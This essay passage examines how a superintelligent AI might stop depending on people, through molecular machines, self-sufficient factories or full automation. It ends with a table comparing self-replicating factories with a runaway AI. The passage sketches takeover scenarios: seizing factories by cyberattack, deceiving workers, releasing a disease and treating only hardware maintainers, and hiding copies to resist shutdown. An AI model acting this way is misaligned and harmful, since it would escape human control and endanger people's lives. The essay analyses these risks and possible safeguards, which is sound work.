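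### When an AI no longer needs people

The two dangers are most serious together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the risks of AI, points out that a superintelligence would have little reason to kill the people who keep its computers running until it had its own manufacturing. Chips wear out and power stations need repairs, and nearly every step of that replacement and repair work involves people. This dependence now protects people even from a hostile AI.

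Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could use molecular machines to end its dependence on humans. Algae are already solar-powered, self-replicating factories only thousandths of a millimetre across. He suggests that an AI could take over such organisms and redesign them until they could build the computers it needed.

Many people doubt this route. Freitas, Merkle and others began a project in the early 2000s to build diamond structures atom by atom, and hoped to have commercial molecular factories by 2030. One early step was to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In one set of simulations, the better of two tools failed to deposit the atoms four times out of five, although a later simulation gave better results. A laboratory group that tried to work with real diamond switched to silicon after ten months because it could get only a few poor images of the surface.

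Those failures are weak evidence about other materials, and molecular machinery can copy itself, as living cells do. The disagreement is mainly about how quickly a superintelligence could solve such problems. It could try out ideas very fast, but accurate simulations take a lot of computing, and physical experiments take time. An AI could shorten the wait by building automated laboratories, but at first it would need people to help build them.

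Ordinary self-sufficient factories would remove the need for any such breakthrough. If people had already built factories that could mine, repair themselves and make chips, an AI would only have to take control of them. It might do so by a cyberattack, or it might already be running them. The ability to make chips is crucial, so Ellery's lunar factory, which would make vacuum tubes instead, would be of little use to such an AI.

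An industrial explosion would have the same effect without any self-contained factory. An automated economy may spread its production over thousands of sites that depend on one another, but if none of them needs human workers, an AI that controlled the economy would not need them either. The need for human labour somewhere in the production chain protects people, and full automation would remove that need.

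This protection has limits even now. An AI could pay people to work for it, or deceive them about what they were building. In one proposed scenario, it releases a disease and gives the only treatment to those who maintain its hardware. It would then need only a small workforce and much less industry than exists today, because most of the economy supplies food, homes and other things that a computer doesn't use. But if other AI systems remained loyal to people, they could help defend the factories.

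People could try to preserve the factories' dependence on humans, for example by keeping human staff in chip plants or giving human officials control of the keys for new factories. Either measure would give them more time to notice a problem. But a country or company that removed the human step might grow faster than those that kept it.

| | Self-replicating factories | Runaway superintelligence |
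|---|---|---|
| Speed | Probably a year or more per doubling with present technology; perhaps months or weeks with new designs | Minutes to copy a model, about three months to train a better one |
| Visibility | High, because of their size, panels and waste heat | Low for software, high for data centres |
| Ease of stopping | Easy while there are few, unless a government defends them | Hard, because the AI may hide copies and resist |
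| Who decides | Owners and governments | Its developers at first, then possibly the AI itself |
| Worst outcome | Automated war, rulers who no longer need their people, or a ruined biosphere | Permanent loss of human control, or extinction once it no longer needs human industry |
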